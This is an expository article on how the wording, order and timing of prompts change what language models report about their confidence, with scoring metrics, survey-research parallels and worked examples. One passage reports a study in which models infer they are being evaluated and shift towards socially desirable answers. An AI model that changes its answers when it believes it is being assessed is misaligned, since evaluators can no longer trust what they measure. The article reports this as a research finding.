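# How the way of asking changes what an AI reports about its own uncertainty

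## What a confidence report is and how it is scored

A confidence report is a language model's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. It may be a number the model writes, a phrase such as "highly likely", or a score that an evaluator computes from the probabilities the model assigns to words. The evaluator obtains each report through an elicitation protocol, which is the full set of choices about when to ask, what text surrounds the question, how to word the question, what form the reply should take and what settings to run the model under. The same model can report very different confidence in the same answer when only the protocol changes.

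Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, asked Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, what the electrode at which oxidation occurs is called. They used ten near-identical instructions, such as "Answer the question with minimal words", and the model correctly answered "the anode" every time. When asked to state its confidence as a number, it wrote 0.95 every time. When asked whether the answer was true, it gave the word "True" a probability of 1.00 under five of the instructions and 0.00 under the other five. With a 123-billion-parameter model from Mistral and a question about the element with the symbol Ti, the stated number instead switched between 1.00 and 0.00. The researchers picked these two cases to illustrate a failure, and confidence in most answers varied far less. On average, rewording the instruction to answer spread stated confidence by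 only about 0.01 and the true/false probability by 0.05 to 0.07.

Even small shifts in reported confidence matter when a system acts on the number. A common design sends an answer to a human reviewer when confidence falls below a threshold, say 0.8. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took the answers Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash gave to 99 trivia questions and, without changing them, asked each model for its confidence again in equivalent words. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed the 0.8 line, so the wording alone determined whether a reviewer would see them. The sample is small, with eight or nine wrong answers per model. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found a much larger shift in a score computed from word probabilities. Across five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters,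 the score averaged 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when the same answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a threshold of 0.5 chosen in one setting would be useless in the other.

Claims about the model itself can also depend on the wording of the prompt. A developer who writes that a model knows the limits of its knowledge is usually relying on confidence reports. That claim is partly about the prompt if a paraphrase would have reversed the finding.

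Researchers have asked language models for confidence in roughly this way since May 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to write a confidence beside its answers to arithmetic problems (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, 2022). Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had Anthropic's models judge whether their own proposed answers were true, and found that larger models judged better (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). Tian, Mitchell and colleagues then showed that chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 could state a probability directly, often with half the calibration error of probabilities estimated by sampling (*Just Ask for Calibration*, 2023). Xiong, Hu and colleagues found that the stated numbers clustered between 80% and 100%, mostly in multiples of five, and were far above the models' accuracy (*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*,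 2023).

### Four signals of confidence

One subtraction problem from the GPT-3 experiments can illustrate every confidence signal in common use. When asked "What is 952 – 55?", the model correctly answers 897.

Stated confidence is the certainty that the model expresses in its output (papers call it verbalized confidence). In the example, GPT-3 goes on to write "61%" or, in a version that uses words, "Medium". The evaluator needs no access to the model's inner workings, so stated confidence is the natural choice for closed commercial models. Evaluators do have to decide what the numbers mean, and they do this differently. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes 70 out of 100 as "moderately confident". In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model picks from ten phrases, each with a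 probability range, and the phrase for 0.7 to 0.8 is "Very good chance". When a model hedges in ordinary prose, someone has to turn the hedge into a number. Tao, Yeh and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate 10,000 such expressions for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025).

Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, Kim and Kang take the geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long:

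$$c_{\text{token}} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T)^{1/T}$$

If GPT-3 wrote 897 as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, its token confidence would be the square root of 0.54, or about 0.73. For multiple-choice questions, *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) uses a simpler method, comparing only the probabilities of the letters A to D at the point where the answer goes. Token confidence measures the probability of a particular string of text, whereas the evaluator cares about the claim it expresses. Lin and colleagues point out that when a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even if the model is sure of the claim. A false sentence can also have a high probability, as in Xiong and colleagues' example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where each word follows naturally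 from the last.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a given answer is correct. For the sum, the evaluator shows the model the question and the answer 897, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True" before the model writes anything. Kadavath and colleagues used a fixed layout with the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. Because the model is judging the claim, it no longer matters that the answer could be phrased in other ways.

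Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers to one question that agree with each other. The usual version checks how many of $K$ further answers match the original:

$$s = \frac{\text{number of further answers that match the original}}{K}$$

If GPT-3 did the sum four more times and wrote 897 three times, its agreement would be 0.75. The figure depends on the rule for what counts as a match and on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. Near temperature zero, a model repeats itself, so agreement is close to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

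Papers do not always use these names in the same way. Tian and colleagues use "label probability" for sampling agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that agree, because they could not see token probabilities in most of the models they studied. Meyer and colleagues, who also had no access to probabilities, use "P(True)" for stated confidence requested after the answer, a number that the model wrote in a second call. A reader who relies on the labels will compare different signals, which often disagree about the same answer.

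### Scoring a set of reports

A single confidence report can hardly be judged right or wrong, because an answer given 80% confidence should be wrong about one time in five. Evaluators therefore score many reports together by comparing them with a record of which answers were correct, and they look for two separate qualities.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 80%, about 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin $B_m$ between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins:

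$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. With $n_r$ right answers $i$ and $n_w$ wrong answers $j$, it runs over every pair and counts a tie as half:

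$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_r n_w}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a model that halved them all would have the same AUROC.

The Brier score, for which lower is better, depends on both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

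$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right. Model A reports 70% confidence every time. Model B reports 95% on the seven right answers and 75% on the three wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (0 is best) | 0 | 0.26 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.21 | 0.17 |

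All of A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one. B's confidence is 0.05 below accuracy on its right answers and 0.75 above accuracy on its wrong ones, so its ECE is the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.26. But B ranks all 21 pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, so its AUROC is 1. A scores better on ECE, and B scores better on the other two measures.

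The measures disagree because they suit different uses. B is clearly the better model for deferral, because any threshold between 75% and 95% sends exactly the three wrong answers to a reviewer, while every threshold for A sends all ten or none. But B is dangerous for a reader who sees a single answer marked "75%", because every answer B marks that way is wrong.

The Brier score splits into three parts that show where each model gains and loses. Group the answers by the confidence they received, with $n_k$ answers at level $c_k$, of which a share $\bar{o}_k$ are right, and let $\bar{o}$ be the share right overall:

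$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a squared form of calibration error, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far the confidence levels separate answers into groups with different accuracy, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers were right, and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models. A has reliability 0 and resolution 0, so its score is 0.21. B has reliability 0.1705 and resolution 0.21, the maximum possible, so its score is 0.1705. B's confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and its whole score comes from the gap between those levels and the actual accuracy.

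Poorly calibrated numbers are easier to fix than uninformative ones. Anyone with a few graded answers could relabel B's 95% as 100% and its 75% as 0%, but relabelling A's constant 70% would not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues found a mild form of B's problem in a model further trained on human preferences. Its probabilities looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature adjustment largely fixed them on three tests. Such corrections depend on the protocol, however. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted with the answer in one context did not work when the answer was in another.

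A pattern like A's appears in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared signals on 842 questions that small Qwen2.5 models, of up to 7 billion parameters, had answered with about 28% accuracy. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, about half the 0.070 of sampling agreement, so an evaluator who reported only ECE would favor it. But its resolution was also half as large, 0.032 against 0.064, and its Brier score was worse, 0.171 against 0.147. After calibration, the stated values mostly stayed near the average accuracy, much like those of a forecaster who announces the historical frequency of rain every morning.

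An ECE figure also depends on choices that its formula does not fix. Grouping all of B's answers into a single bin would cut its ECE from 0.26 to 0.19, because overconfidence on the wrong answers and underconfidence on the right ones would partly cancel. Meyer and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of answers and score only the answer the model gave. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, use bins of equal width and score the model's confidence in all four options of each multiple-choice question, three of which are always wrong. The two studies' ECE figures therefore measure largely different things, and such figures are safe to compare only within one study.

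Grading the answers needs as much care as recording the confidences. When Meyer and colleagues inspected the 14 answers from DeepSeek Flash that automatic grading had marked wrong, they found that four were correct, including one that gave a fuller form of a name in the answer key. They dropped a fifth question as disputed. If a correct answer given with 95% confidence is marked wrong, it looks exactly like overconfidence. Replies without a usable number pose a similar problem. Kim and Kang leave them out, while *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* counts them as wrong answers given with full confidence, which raises the measured error of any model that has trouble with the format.

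A confidence estimator can do well on all three measures without taking the answer into account. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and scored an estimator that used only the difficulty of each question. It reached an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such an estimator would give "the anode" and "the cathode" the same confidence as answers to the same question, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them.

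### What a change of protocol can change

Whether a shift in reported confidence counts against a model depends on what the new protocol changed. It may have changed the event the model was judging, the information the model had, or only how the model reported its judgment. The shift is clearly a measurement artefact only in the last case.

A small change in the question can change the event that a confidence report is about. Kadavath and colleagues distinguish P(True), the probability that a particular answer is correct, from P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, assessed before it gives an answer. A footnote in their paper credits Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks at random will succeed about three times in four, so its confidence before answering should be 0.75.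 Its confidence afterwards should be 1 if it said 12 and 0 if it said 13. The reports before and after answering concern different events, so a difference between them does not show that the model is unstable.

More information should change confidence. In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues showed a model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was true. In their example, the model is asked who was the third president of the United States and has to judge the answer James Monroe, after seeing a list that contains Thomas Jefferson twice. The event is the same as before, but the model can now see what else it might have said. Its judgments became clearly better on short-answer tasks, and less so on long ones such as writing code. P(IK) also rose when the researchers supplied a document relevant to the question. In cases like these, the evaluator has to check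 the shift against the record of right answers, because its size alone doesn't show whether confidence moved towards the truth.

Changes of reporting are the only changes for which the correct shift, zero, is known in advance. Meyer and colleagues asked for the probability that a fixed answer was correct, then for the probability that it was incorrect, and subtracted the second figure from one. The two results should be identical, but they differed by an average of 0.043 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.066 for Claude Sonnet 5. This moved 4% and 6% of the answers, respectively, across the 0.8 threshold. Asking for a figure from 0 to 10 instead of a percentage is also a change of reporting, as are the ten instructions about the anode, none of which had any bearing on whether the answer was right.

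Some changes are hard to classify. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers either in the model's own turn or in the user's. Six open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters reported more confidence in answers placed in their own turn, by 0.16 on average for P(True) and 0.27 for confidence in words, although the event is the same in both arrangements. Authorship could be evidence of correctness, since a model that is usually right has some reason to trust its own answers over a stranger's. It was not evidence in this experiment, because the researchers put every option, right or wrong, in both places, but the models had no way to detect this. Calibration was worse when the answer appeared as the model's own.

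Many published comparisons also change several things at once. Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for an answer and a probability together, or for the answer first and the probability in a second round. On trivia questions, the ECE was 0.068 with the joint request and 0.131 with the separate one. Timing may not be the only cause of this difference, because ChatGPT generated new answers in each version, so the probabilities may be about different answers. To isolate reporting, an experimenter has to fix the answer first, as Meyer and colleagues did, and then keep everything the model reads the same except the request for confidence.

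## What survey research teaches about question order and context

Polling organisations encountered question-order effects decades before anyone asked a language model how sure it was. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports that 50% called Clinton honest when he came first and 57% when he came second. Gore's rating fell from 68% when he came first to 60% when he came second.

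A pollster who used only one order would have missed its effect. Gore led by 10 points in one half of the sample and by 11 in the other, and neither result looks unusual by itself. Only a comparison between the halves shows that Gore led by 18 points when each man's question came first and by 3 when each came second. In this design, called a split-ballot experiment, survey researchers assign versions of a questionnaire at random and compare the answers. An order effect is a change in answers due to a question's place in the sequence, and a context effect is a change due to other material the respondent has seen.

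### How people arrive at an answer

The usual explanation of such effects comes from *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), by the psychologists Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski. In their account, a respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant memories and beliefs, forms a judgment from them, and reports it in the format the questionnaire allows. Order and context can affect all four steps, and people can skip steps or go back to earlier ones.

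Survey questions are full of vague words, so how people understand them depends on context. "The way things are going in this country" could refer to the economy, the government or public morals, and a respondent who has just answered a question about the president has a reason to think of the government. The earlier question also affects what the respondent recalls, because nobody reviews everything they know about a country before answering, and whatever came up a moment ago carries extra weight. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes a December 2008 poll in which 88% of people who had just rated George W. Bush's performance as president said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going, compared with 78% of those who had not.

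A classic experiment from 1948 shows that question order can affect judgment. Interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it. Hyman and Sheatsley reported in *The Current Status of American Public Opinion* (1950) that about 37% said yes when this question came first, but 73% did when they had first answered whether a Communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters. Most people in the second group had just claimed this right for their own side, which made it awkward to refuse it to the other. Support for admitting American reporters fell from 90% to 66% when that question came second. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, in a less hostile political climate, and support for admitting Communist reporters still rose from about 55% to 75% when that question came second.

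The answer options can change a report even when the question and its position stay the same. For *Response Scales* (1985), Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues asked 132 German adults how much television they watched a day. One group's scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". On the first scale 16% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% on the second. Few people keep count of their viewing, so they appear to have taken the middle of the scale as typical and placed themselves relative to it. The scale therefore influenced the estimate as well as how people expressed it.

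In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues reran 13 published psychology experiments in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people in total. The reporter question and the television scales both replicated. Two experiments on subtler cues, which tested whether a glimpse of a flag or of money would shift people's political attitudes, did not. These failures suggest that not every stray cue will change an answer. The two experiments that replicated gave respondents something they could use in answering, a principle in the reporter question and an apparent norm in the television scales.

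### Which way the answers move

In assimilation, an answer shifts towards the earlier material, and in contrast, it shifts away. The Clinton and Gore ratings show assimilation, since each man's rating moved towards the other's. Gallup found contrast in March 1995, when it asked about two Republican leaders, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole. Dole was more trusted than Gingrich when each was asked about first, and the gap was wider when each was asked about second.

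Some order effects fit neither description. In June 1996 Gallup asked how many white people dislike black people, and how many black people dislike white people. More people answered "many" or "almost all" to each question when it came second. In 1999 Gallup asked whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Each player got less support when the question about him came second. The table gives the results for all four pairs, calculated from Wang and Busemeyer's data. It leaves out people with no opinion, so the Clinton and Gore figures are higher than those above.

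| Pair of questions | Yes, asked first | Yes, asked second | Gave different answers to the two questions, in each order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton / Gore honest | 53% / 76% | 59% / 67% | 22.1% and 22.5% |
| Gingrich / Dole honest | 48% / 69% | 41% / 71% | 40.3% and 40.6% |
| White / black hostility common | 42% / 46% | 54% / 56% | 17.9% and 19.8% |
| Rose / Jackson eligible | 66% / 48% | 54% / 36% | 34.2% and 19.0% |

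Wang and Busemeyer repeated the racial hostility experiment in the laboratory with 224 people and found a larger effect. The share who thought white hostility was common rose from 31% when that question came first to 54% when it came second. They also reproduced an assimilation effect from a national survey on affirmative action, in which support for programs for women and support for programs for racial minorities were closer together when each was asked about second. Each effect went in the same direction when repeated, but that direction would have been hard to predict from the form of the questions, because answers about Clinton and Gore moved closer together while answers about Gingrich and Dole moved further apart under the same wording.

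Two other biases can occur without an earlier question. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree or say yes regardless of the content. Satisficing, a term the survey researcher Jon Krosnick applied to questionnaires in 1991, means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. A satisficing respondent may take the first option that seems good enough, which produces primacy, a preference for options near the top of a printed list. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, respondents remember the last options best, so recency, a preference for options near the end, is more common.

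### A regularity beneath the order effects

The last column of the table shows something odd. Reversing the Clinton and Gore questions moved each man's rating by several points, but the share of people who gave the two men different answers hardly changed. Wang and Busemeyer call this the QQ equality, for "quantum question". For two yes/no questions $A$ and $B$, let $P_{AB}$ be a probability when $A$ comes first and $P_{BA}$ when $B$ does:

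$$q = P_{AB}(\text{answers differ}) - P_{BA}(\text{answers differ}) = 0$$

Probability theory doesn't require this, because different people answer in the two orders. Yet Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, found strong support for it across 72 datasets, 70 from national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and two from laboratory experiments.

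The equality fails for Rose and Jackson, where $q$ is 0.15, as Wang and Busemeyer had reason to expect. The interviewer introduced each player with a sentence about the gambling charges against him, so the second question came with new information as well as a new position. According to Inside Science, the researchers also found that the symmetry disappeared in a survey with a third question between the two. The equality therefore applies when the only relevant change in context is the answer to the question immediately before.

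Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum measurement. Their model represents a person's belief as an arrow in a space of possible opinions. Answering a question turns the arrow to line up with the answer, and the next question starts from there. The order of the turns can change the probabilities of the answers, which produces order effects, but the chance of answering yes to one question and no to the other is the same in both orders. The claim is only about the form of the mathematics, and Wang has stressed that it does not make the brain a quantum computer.

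Other researchers have disputed the quantum model. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that conventional quantum theory cannot account for both order effects and people's tendency to repeat an answer when asked the same question again. Busemeyer and Wang (2017) replied in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* with an experiment on 325 people. They asked one question, then another, then the first again, and reported that the results supported the quantum account.

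Even without settling that dispute, it is easy to show that the equality doesn't identify a quantum process, or any other. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a simple classical habit also satisfies it. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer with probability $r$, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If $a$ and $b$ are the chances of a yes to $A$ and $B$ in first place, then:

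$$P_{AB}(\text{answers differ}) = (1-r)\,\bigl[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\bigr]$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so $q$ is zero. The order effect remains, because the chance of a yes to $B$ when it is asked second is $b + r(a-b)$. In Gallup's poll, Clinton was rated at 50% and Gore at 68% when asked about first. With $r$ set to 0.4, the formula predicts 57% for Clinton and 61% for Gore when asked about second, compared with the 57% and 60% that Gallup found.

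The fit is good, but repetition is a poor explanation of how people answer. It predicts that about 30% of people will answer differently about the two men, but only 22% did. Repetition can also only pull ratings together, so it cannot explain why the ratings of Gingrich and Dole moved apart. Kang notes that Wang and colleagues had tested a repetition model across their surveys. The model predicts bigger shifts when the ratings the two items get when asked first are further apart, but the correlation between gap and shift was 0.04.

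Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, offer a more serious classical rival, in which people reason by ordinary probability but with random noise, and an earlier question primes the answer to a later one. Their model also explains two regularities in people's numerical probability estimates that they argue the quantum model cannot. On average, the estimates come close to passing one test of coherence but badly fail another. The first test is the addition law, which requires $P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B)$ to equal zero. In three sets of estimates, about the weather and about political and economic events, the average was between −0.07 and 0.03. The second test is whether estimates for "$A$ and $B$" and "$A$ and not $B$" add up to the estimate for $A$. The same people's estimates exceeded it by 0.25 to 0.38 on average.

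### Language models as survey respondents

Researchers began giving opinion surveys to language models partly in the hope of replacing some human respondents, so they needed to know whether models shared human response biases. In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models using changes of wording and format known to shift human answers. The models generally failed to show the human pattern, especially those further trained on human preferences. Their answers also shifted in response to changes, such as typing errors, that don't significantly affect people's answers. *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* put questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models of that period. The models' answers depended mainly on the order and labels of the options, and the models tended to choose whichever option was labelled "A".

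In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) used 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. They asked nine models each question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each altered form, for 167,400 interviews in all. When they reversed the list of options, every model chose the originally first option more often now that it came last. The increase ranged from 5% in one model to about twentyfold in another. A later version covers 18 models and 334,800 interviews, and according to Kang, almost all of the models showed recency bias, a tendency to favor the last option.

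Reversing the order of the options affected larger models less. The distribution of answers stayed exactly the same on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 50% for Llama-3.3-70B, but on none for Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. It is not entirely clear what the reversal changed. According to the method section, the numbers stayed in place while the options moved, but in the worked example each option keeps its own number. If the numbers stayed in place, a preference for a high number would look the same as a preference for the last position.

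Recency bias in a model also has no obvious human counterpart, because the questions were in writing, where people tend to favor the first options, and a model has the whole list available when it answers. The direction of the bias isn't consistent either. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested six newer models, among them GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by asking each question 33 times, with the options reversed in 12 of them. On average, the models favored the first option by only 2.1 percentage points, and 83% of the combinations of model and question produced the same answer all 33 times. GPT-5 mini was the exception, with order effects of up to 23 points on yes/no questions, so the average for a group of models is a poor guide to any one of them.

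Question-order effects like those Gallup measured also appear in models. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked people and four open models about affordable housing nearby and further away, in random order. Changing the order shifted the main estimate of how much distance mattered by 0.10 to 0.37 in the models. The human estimate shifted by 0.036, which was not distinguishable from zero. The study did not directly compare these shifts, and the uncertainty around the human figure is wide enough to include the shifts of two of the models, so the results don't establish that all four models were more sensitive than people.

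In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean model K-EXAONE each answer a national media survey as about 8,000 invented Koreans. Gemini's average error against the real survey was about 17 percentage points. Every persona had seen the questions in the same order, so Kim and Cho ran Gemini again with the order randomized. It still underestimated how many people watch short-form video, so the fixed order did not cause that error. K-EXAONE's errors looked like acquiescence, since its answers were too high across the questionnaire.

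The number of questions can matter too. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues varied how many items of a personality test a model saw at once. They found that models could infer from the questions that someone was evaluating their personality, and then shifted towards socially desirable answers.

### When there is no distribution to test

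Kang tested the QQ equality on a language model, which exposed a problem that affects much of this research. A poll's distribution of answers comes from many respondents, whereas Kang's came from the probabilities that a single model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, gave to the two permitted answers. For each of 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from historical surveys, Kang asked the first question and recorded the probabilities, then placed each possible answer in the conversation in turn and asked the second question after it. Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions in reverse order.

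For 17 of the 18 pairs, the answers were nearly deterministic, meaning that one answer had a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the readings. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll barely helped, since the answers to seven of the eight pairs tested that way were still nearly deterministic. The equality failed for 13 pairs and held for five, but these results are weak evidence of how the model handles order. In one pair that satisfied the equality, the model always answered no to both questions in one order, and answered yes to both with probability 0.39 in the other. The probability of differing answers was zero in both orders, so the equality held despite a large order effect.

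The arbitrary answer labels affected the results as much as the questions did. For 13 of the pairs the model had to answer "A" or "B", and Kang ran each pair twice, swapping the meanings of the letters. For four pairs, the swap changed the conclusion about whether the equality held. For one pair from 1997, $q$ was −0.56 with one assignment of letters and +0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 is far from both results.

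Kang's model may also be unusual. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how a first answer affects the next in 22 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In a typical conversation, Armstrong asked "Is chess a sport?", supplied "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer, and then asked a different question about chess. The two versions differed only in that one word, so any difference in the second answer must have come from it. Across 3,600 pairs of questions, the first answer sometimes pulled the second towards it and sometimes pushed it away, much like assimilation and contrast in people.

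Armstrong traced the effect to one internal signal that records whether the first answer was yes or no. Strengthening the "yes" signal pushed the second answer towards "no" for at most 21% of questions in three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In the instruction-trained versions of those models, the figure was 14% to 49%. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model Kang used, it was 96%, and a change to the general instructions at the start of the conversation reversed the effect. Question order could easily have the opposite effect in other models from the one found in this model alone.

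### Where the analogy with people breaks down

Order effects are easier to measure in a model than in a person, provided that the system does not carry memory between conversations. Gallup needed two groups because anyone who had already rated Clinton could no longer rate Gore without being influenced by that first question. An evaluator can start a new conversation with the same model and put the same question first, second or alone. Armstrong's design also supplies both possible first answers, including one the model would rarely have given, which a pollster cannot do with a person.

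Samples from a model are harder to interpret than samples of people. Gallup's finding that 57% of respondents called Clinton honest reflects disagreement among several hundred people, whereas a model's yes in 57 of 100 runs reflects how one system's output varies under one prompt. More runs make the model's figure more precise but add no new respondents. The 167,400 interviews by Rupprecht and colleagues come from nine models, so they are strong evidence about those nine and much weaker evidence about models in general. Kang suggests that a mixture of models or personas comes closer to the variety in a population. The evaluator still has to choose the mixture and report its parts separately, because opposite effects can cancel in the average.

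The human explanations may not apply to models either. Satisficing explains primacy in people as a way to save effort, but these experiments do not show that a model favors the last option for that reason. Whatever the cause, researchers can still use the same experimental method on models, changing one feature of the questionnaire, keeping the rest fixed and comparing the answers.

When an AI reports its confidence in factual answers, researchers can check which question order gives more accurate reports by comparing them with how often the answers are right. Gallup could not say which order gave the better figure, because there is no correct share of Americans who should trust Clinton.

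## Choosing when to ask: before, with or after the answer

An evaluator can ask a model how likely it is to get a question right, or wait for the answer and ask how likely that answer is to be right. If the answers can be graded, the evaluator can find out which timing gives better reports. But the comparison needs some care because the two requests concern different events, as in the composite-number example.

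### Two different probabilities

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define both events for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning, $\hat{y}$ the answer, and $c$ the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

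Before-answer confidence is the chance that an attempt will succeed, averaged over all the attempts the model might make. After-answer confidence is the chance that one particular attempt has succeeded, given everything the model wrote. Before-answer confidence should therefore equal the average of after-answer confidence over the possible attempts.

Suppose a model gets a certain question right in 60% of its attempts. In half of the attempts the reasoning holds together, and 90% of those answers are right. In the other half the model guesses at a step, and only 30% are right. A perfectly calibrated model would report 0.6 before answering, and either 0.9 or 0.3 afterwards. The expected Brier score is 0.24 for the before-answer report and 0.15 for the after-answer report. The difference, 0.09, is the average squared change in confidence, and the same relation holds for ideal reports in general:

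$$E\bigl[(c-p_{\text{before}})^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(c-p_{\text{after}})^2\bigr] + E\bigl[(p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}})^2\bigr]$$

The last term cannot be negative, so a model that used its information perfectly would never get a worse Brier score by waiting until after it answers to state its confidence. If a real model's score does get worse, the model is misusing the information from its own work.

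Before-answer confidence also can't distinguish between attempts at the same question, so it can separate right answers from wrong ones only when some questions are harder than others. If every question in a test were equally hard for a model, even a perfect before-answer report would be the same for every question, like Model A's constant 70% in the earlier example.

Finlay and colleagues came close to producing a real Model A. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, rewarding both right answers and accurate confidence. The larger model, trained to state its confidence only before reasoning, reached an ECE of 0.023 on 1,000 test problems, but its AUROC was only 0.508. When another version was trained to state its confidence both before and after, its after-answer confidence had almost the same ECE, 0.022, but an AUROC of 0.797. The training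 method may partly explain the low AUROC of the first version. The researchers noticed that before-answer confidence could collapse to a handful of values early in training, because the reward for it hardly varied between attempts at the same problem. The smaller model did better when asked only beforehand, with an AUROC of 0.681, but this was still well below the 0.806 of the version that reported twice.

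The two kinds of report also need different grading. In CALIBER, the target for before-answer confidence is the share of the model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and the target for after-answer confidence is whether the particular attempt succeeded. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, the results on mathematics problems were mixed, with a slightly better ECE for the smaller model. On three tests of other subjects, the swap made the ECE of after-answer reports worse for both models. On trivia questions, for example, the larger model's ECE rose from 0.111 to 0.256. The swapped version of that model had a different training schedule, which may account for some of the gap. But there is good reason to expect a gap, because training after-answer confidence to match the success rate of all attempts teaches a model to disregard the answer it has just given.

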